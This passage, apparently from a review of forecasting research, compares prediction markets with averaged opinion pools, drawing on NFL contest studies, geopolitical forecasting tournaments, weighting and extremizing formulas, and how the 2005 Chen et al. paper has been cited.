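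Moving towards the price is also often the wrong response in the model. A student with a G who bids 118.75 and sees a price of 103.75 should conclude that there are three G clues and raise the bid to 150, further from the price. Students who follow the price bring their bids closer together without working out what the others know.

### Do markets bring people to one forecast?

Chen, Chu and Mullen see consensus as one of the main advantages of markets over opinion pools. They argue that people in a market revise their forecasts as they watch the price, until everyone's forecast equals it. A pool combines experts' forecasts into one number, but the experts still disagree.

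In the model, traders provably come to agree on a forecast, but the matching contract shows that this forecast can use none of their information. The experiment gives the claim limited support. Students may well have drifted towards a common number, but more than a third of majority markets still ended on the wrong side of 100. Agreement is useful to someone who wants an accurate forecast only if it comes from shared evidence.

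Football contracts are probably closer to the majority contract than to parity. News of an injured quarterback lowers a team's chances almost regardless of what else a trader knows, so bids should carry some information. If traders had combined many independent clues as the theory describes, prices should have been far more accurate than the average of stated opinions, as in the example where the market reaches 0.94 and the pools stay at 0.8. But on the NFL games the markets were only slightly more accurate. Perhaps football fans mostly know the same things and so learn little from each other, or perhaps traders on the exchanges were about as bad at reading prices as the students were. We can't tell which from the accuracy scores alone.

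## What did later studies and debates make of the result?

Over more seasons of football, markets remained slightly more accurate than the simple average of contest forecasts. On questions about world politics, the simple average was much less accurate than market prices, but averages that gave more weight to recent forecasts and accurate forecasters were about as accurate as the markets.

### Better ways to average football forecasts

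Chen and colleagues ended the 2005 paper by suggesting tests of "expert algorithms", which adjust each person's weight after every result and have a mathematical limit on how badly they can do. In work first presented in 2006, Dani and colleagues tried several of these, along with standard machine-learning methods such as decision trees, on 1,319 games from the 2000 to 2004 seasons of the same contest. They found no evidence that any method consistently picked winners better than the simple average.

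One method, called Variance, beat the simple average on the quadratic score in all five seasons. Its name comes from its assumption that each person's forecasts scatter around the true probability by an amount typical of that person. The method starts from the simple average, measures how far each person's forecasts usually are from it, and gives less weight to people who are further away, so someone twice as far away gets a quarter of the weight. It then recalculates the average and repeats the process, without using the game results.

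Variance led the simple average by 65 points (2002) to 418 points (2000), or about 0.65 points per game over the five seasons. In the 2005 study, NewsFutures led the linear pool by 2.4 points per game. The evidence for Variance is also fairly weak. In 2003 and 2004 it won more games than it lost against the simple average, but only at a significance level of 0.1. When Dani and colleagues used only people who had played several seasons in a row, Variance beat the average in one of three periods. Still, Variance earned 3,498 points in 2003, more than either market, so a slightly better pool might have erased the markets' lead in the season the 2005 study covered.

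In Dani and colleagues' season-by-season comparison, the six other methods all scored below the simple average in 2004, the only season the researchers had not used to choose settings. They explain that the expert algorithms often gave large weights to players who made bold forecasts, started well and then lost heavily. This supports the 2005 finding, based on a single formula, that weighting by past score doesn't help much in football.

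One of the six was a simulated market. Each contestant became a trader who started with their contest forecast and then moved it halfway toward the market price. Good forecasters grew richer and so had more influence on later prices. This market beat the simple average in only two of the five seasons. Since it used the same opinions as the pool, any lead the real exchanges had may have come more from what their traders knew than from how prices combine opinions.

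### How big is the markets' lead?

In 2010 Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves, Duncan Watts and David Pennock, all at Yahoo, published *Prediction Without Markets*. They used contest forecasts for 2,017 NFL games from 2000 to 2007 and measured accuracy by root mean squared error. The error was 0.46 for both TradeSports and the Las Vegas betting market, and 0.47 for the contest average. When they converted the forecasts into predicted point differences, the markets' error was 13.3 points and the contest average's was 0.1 points, or about 1%, higher.

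The 2005 results look the same on this scale. Taking square roots of the mean squared errors gives 0.46 for both markets and 0.47 for the linear pool. But these figures are rounded, so with 0.46 against 0.47 the markets' lead could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 7 quadratic points per game. The larger study is also not independent confirmation, since it used the same contest, included the 2003 season and shared an author with the 2005 paper.

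Its main contribution was to change the question. Goel and co-authors argued that earlier researchers had ranked forecasting methods without asking whether the differences were large enough to matter. They found that very cheap methods came close to the markets:

| Method | Error in win probability |
|---|---|
| Las Vegas market and TradeSports | 0.46 |
| Average of contest forecasts | 0.47 |
| Formula using home advantage and recent win-loss records | 0.47 |
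| Paid online workers who said they were confident | 0.47 |
| Always giving the home team a 58% chance | 0.49 |

The online workers earned three cents per forecast regardless of accuracy, while gamblers in Nevada bet more than $1.1 billion on football in 2008.

However, percentages of total error make the gaps look smaller than they are, because most of the error in football forecasts comes from luck. A forecast that always gave the home team the same chance had an error of 14.5 points on the point difference, and even the markets improved on it by only 1.2 points. The contest average's improvement was about a twelfth smaller than the markets', and the win-loss formula's was a third smaller.

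The authors accept that small advantages matter to people who place thousands of bets. They also note that markets can react quickly. For example, the price of a contract on Colin Powell winning the 1996 Republican nomination collapsed within minutes after he scheduled a press conference. But they suspect most decisions don't need such fast updates, and conclude that people should weigh the cost of running a market against what may be a modest benefit.

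### Questions about world politics

Football may be an unusually easy test for opinion pools. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) point out that fans see so many statistics and betting lines that their opinions may follow the market. The football studies also compared different groups of people, who had chosen whether to trade or enter a contest.

A forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency allowed better comparisons. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in markets or to state probabilities, alone or in teams. Over two seasons and 261 events, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of stated probabilities. But team forecasts beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records,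 and recalibrated the result.

The teams had up to 15 members, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. Members could work together, so discussion as well as the better formula may have helped them win.

Dana and colleagues instead compared prices and stated beliefs from the same people. In the tournament's third year, 535 traders had to state a probability each time they placed an order. The 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether China would seize a disputed shoal by a certain date, stayed open for 102 days on average. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which here adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no". Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.5.

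| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Average of the most recent 20% | 0.249 |
| The same, weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| The same, pushed towards 0 or 1 | 0.210 |
| Average of the price and the final pool | 0.210 |

The simple average trailed the market by 0.056, or about 11 points on the football contest's quadratic score. That is more than four times NewsFutures' lead over the linear pool. The final pool did slightly better than the market, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.15).

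These traders saw the market prices before they stated their beliefs, so the pool contained information from the market. The experiment shows that a market's operators can learn more by also asking traders what they think. The 2017 study is better evidence that a pool can do well without a market, because it put traders and poll respondents in separate groups.

Timing mattered in both studies. In the first half of the time each question was open, Dana and colleagues' pool scored 0.232 and the market 0.271 (lower is better). In the second half, the market was slightly ahead, at 0.185 to the pool's 0.191. The 2005 study used prices from the day of the game, so it may have measured the markets when they were most accurate.

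### Why did weighting and extremizing help?

Weighting people by past accuracy brought no benefit in Chen and colleagues' study, but it lowered the Brier score from 0.249 to 0.217 in the geopolitical data. One likely reason is that the weights were much more unequal than in the 2005 formula. Dana and colleagues first gave people weights from 0.1 to 1 based on past accuracy, then raised these to the fourth power, which they had chosen using data from earlier years. This gave the best forecaster 10,000 times the weight of the worst. The weights also seem to have reflected how often people updated their forecasts, so past accuracy may not explain the whole gain.

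The questions were different too. People who keep looking for news have an advantage on questions that stay open for months, so skill may vary more, and more persistently, among those forecasters than among football fans who read the same coverage. This is only a guess, because neither study tested the other's weights on its own data.

Pushing an average towards 0 or 1 is called extremizing. Dana and colleagues used the formula

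p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

which turns 0.8 into 0.94. This is the right correction in the earlier example of two traders with independent clues, since neither trader's forecast allows for the other's clue. But if both traders had the same clue, 0.8 would already be the best forecast and 0.94 would be overconfident.

That may be why bolder forecasts did not help in football. The formula would raise a favorite's chances from 70% to 84%, but the pools' favorites won only 69% of their games. The 2005 study did not test extremizing directly, but the logarithmic pool, which also gave bolder forecasts, did worse than the linear pool on every proper scoring rule. Even in the geopolitical data, extremizing improved the Brier score by only 0.007.

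Laboratory experiments also suggest that which method is more accurate depends on who knows what. Palan, Huber and Senninger (2019) gave each person a different part of the information needed to calculate an asset's value. Prices from a continuous market were clearly more accurate than the mean or median forecast. But in *Prediction Markets: Alternative Mechanisms for Complex Environments with Few Traders* (2010), Healy and colleagues found that a poll repeated over several rounds beat the market when information was complex and traders were few.

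### Does it help to combine markets and pools?

The 2005 paper left open whether combining market prices with other forecasts would be more accurate. In Dana and colleagues' data, the average of the price and the final pool was significantly better than the price alone (p = 0.004) and beat it on 85% of the questions, but it was no better than the pool alone. Collecting beliefs only during the first 30 days of each question would have given a score of 0.218, about half of the full pool's improvement over the price.

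Averaging market prices with the pool's forecasts helps more when the two disagree more, just as averaging does within a pool. Dana and colleagues' scores imply that prices and the pool typically differed by about 13 percentage points. With a gap that size, the average of the two forecasts would score about 1.7 points higher under the football contest's quadratic rule than the mean of their separate scores.

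Combining the market with the opinion pool would probably help less in football. NewsFutures led the linear pool by 2.4 points per game, so the mean of their scores was 1.2 points below NewsFutures' score. An equal average of their forecasts would have matched NewsFutures only if the forecasts typically differed by about 11 percentage points. That seems unlikely, because prices on the two exchanges differed by only 3.4 points on average. A combination that gave the market more weight might have helped a little.

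### Arithmetic or geometric averages?

Writers on forecasting forums have argued about a related choice between the arithmetic mean of probabilities (the linear pool) and the geometric mean of odds (the logarithmic pool).

The forum post *Aggregating forecasts* mentions one argument for the geometric mean, a property called external Bayesianity, which means that the result is the same whether people update on shared evidence before or after pooling. If two people say 0.5 and 0.8 and then both see evidence that doubles the odds, the logarithmic pool gives 0.8 in either order. The linear pool gives 0.78 if they update first and 0.79 if they pool first.

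*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean. If one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and you don't know which to trust, the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2%, while the arithmetic mean gives 5.5%. The difference could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to insure against a disaster.

Reeves and Pennock tested several formulas on the football contest's 2004 season. The arithmetic mean of probabilities beat the geometric mean and every method they tried that averaged odds. But they found some evidence that averaging odds works better if one can identify the best forecasters in advance and use only them. This fits the 2005 study, in which the logarithmic pool improved when it included only the top 200 players.

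### How have others cited the paper?

Dani and colleagues cite the 2005 paper, under a slightly different title, as finding that a simple average was about as accurate as market prices. *Prediction Without Markets* cites both papers for the claim that pooled expert forecasts are comparable to markets in football. Neither citing paper discusses the low statistical power of the 2005 significance tests.

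Dana and colleagues discuss the 2010 football study but do not cite the 2005 paper. A forum thread about AI and elites also quotes the 2010 study, which is the Yahoo football comparison.

Other researchers have cited the paper imprecisely. Sprenger, Bolster and Venkateswaran (2007), in *Conditional Prediction Markets as Corporate Decision Support Systems*, list it as a comparison of markets with opinion polls. They also write that markets outperform "opinion pools and polls", although the 2005 paper found no significant difference between markets and pools. *When are prediction market prices most informative?* (2018) also lists it among comparisons with opinion polls, and its bibliography misprints "pools" in the title as "polls".

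The mistake matters because an ordinary opinion poll is easier for a market to beat. Election pollsters ask people how they would vote today, not how likely each candidate is to win. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) repeats the finding that the Iowa Electronic Markets, a long-running election exchange, significantly outperformed polls more than 100 days before an election. But a candidate's early lead in the polls often shrinks. According to *Prediction Without Markets*, the political scientists Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien corrected the polls for this and produced better forecasts than the Iowa market.
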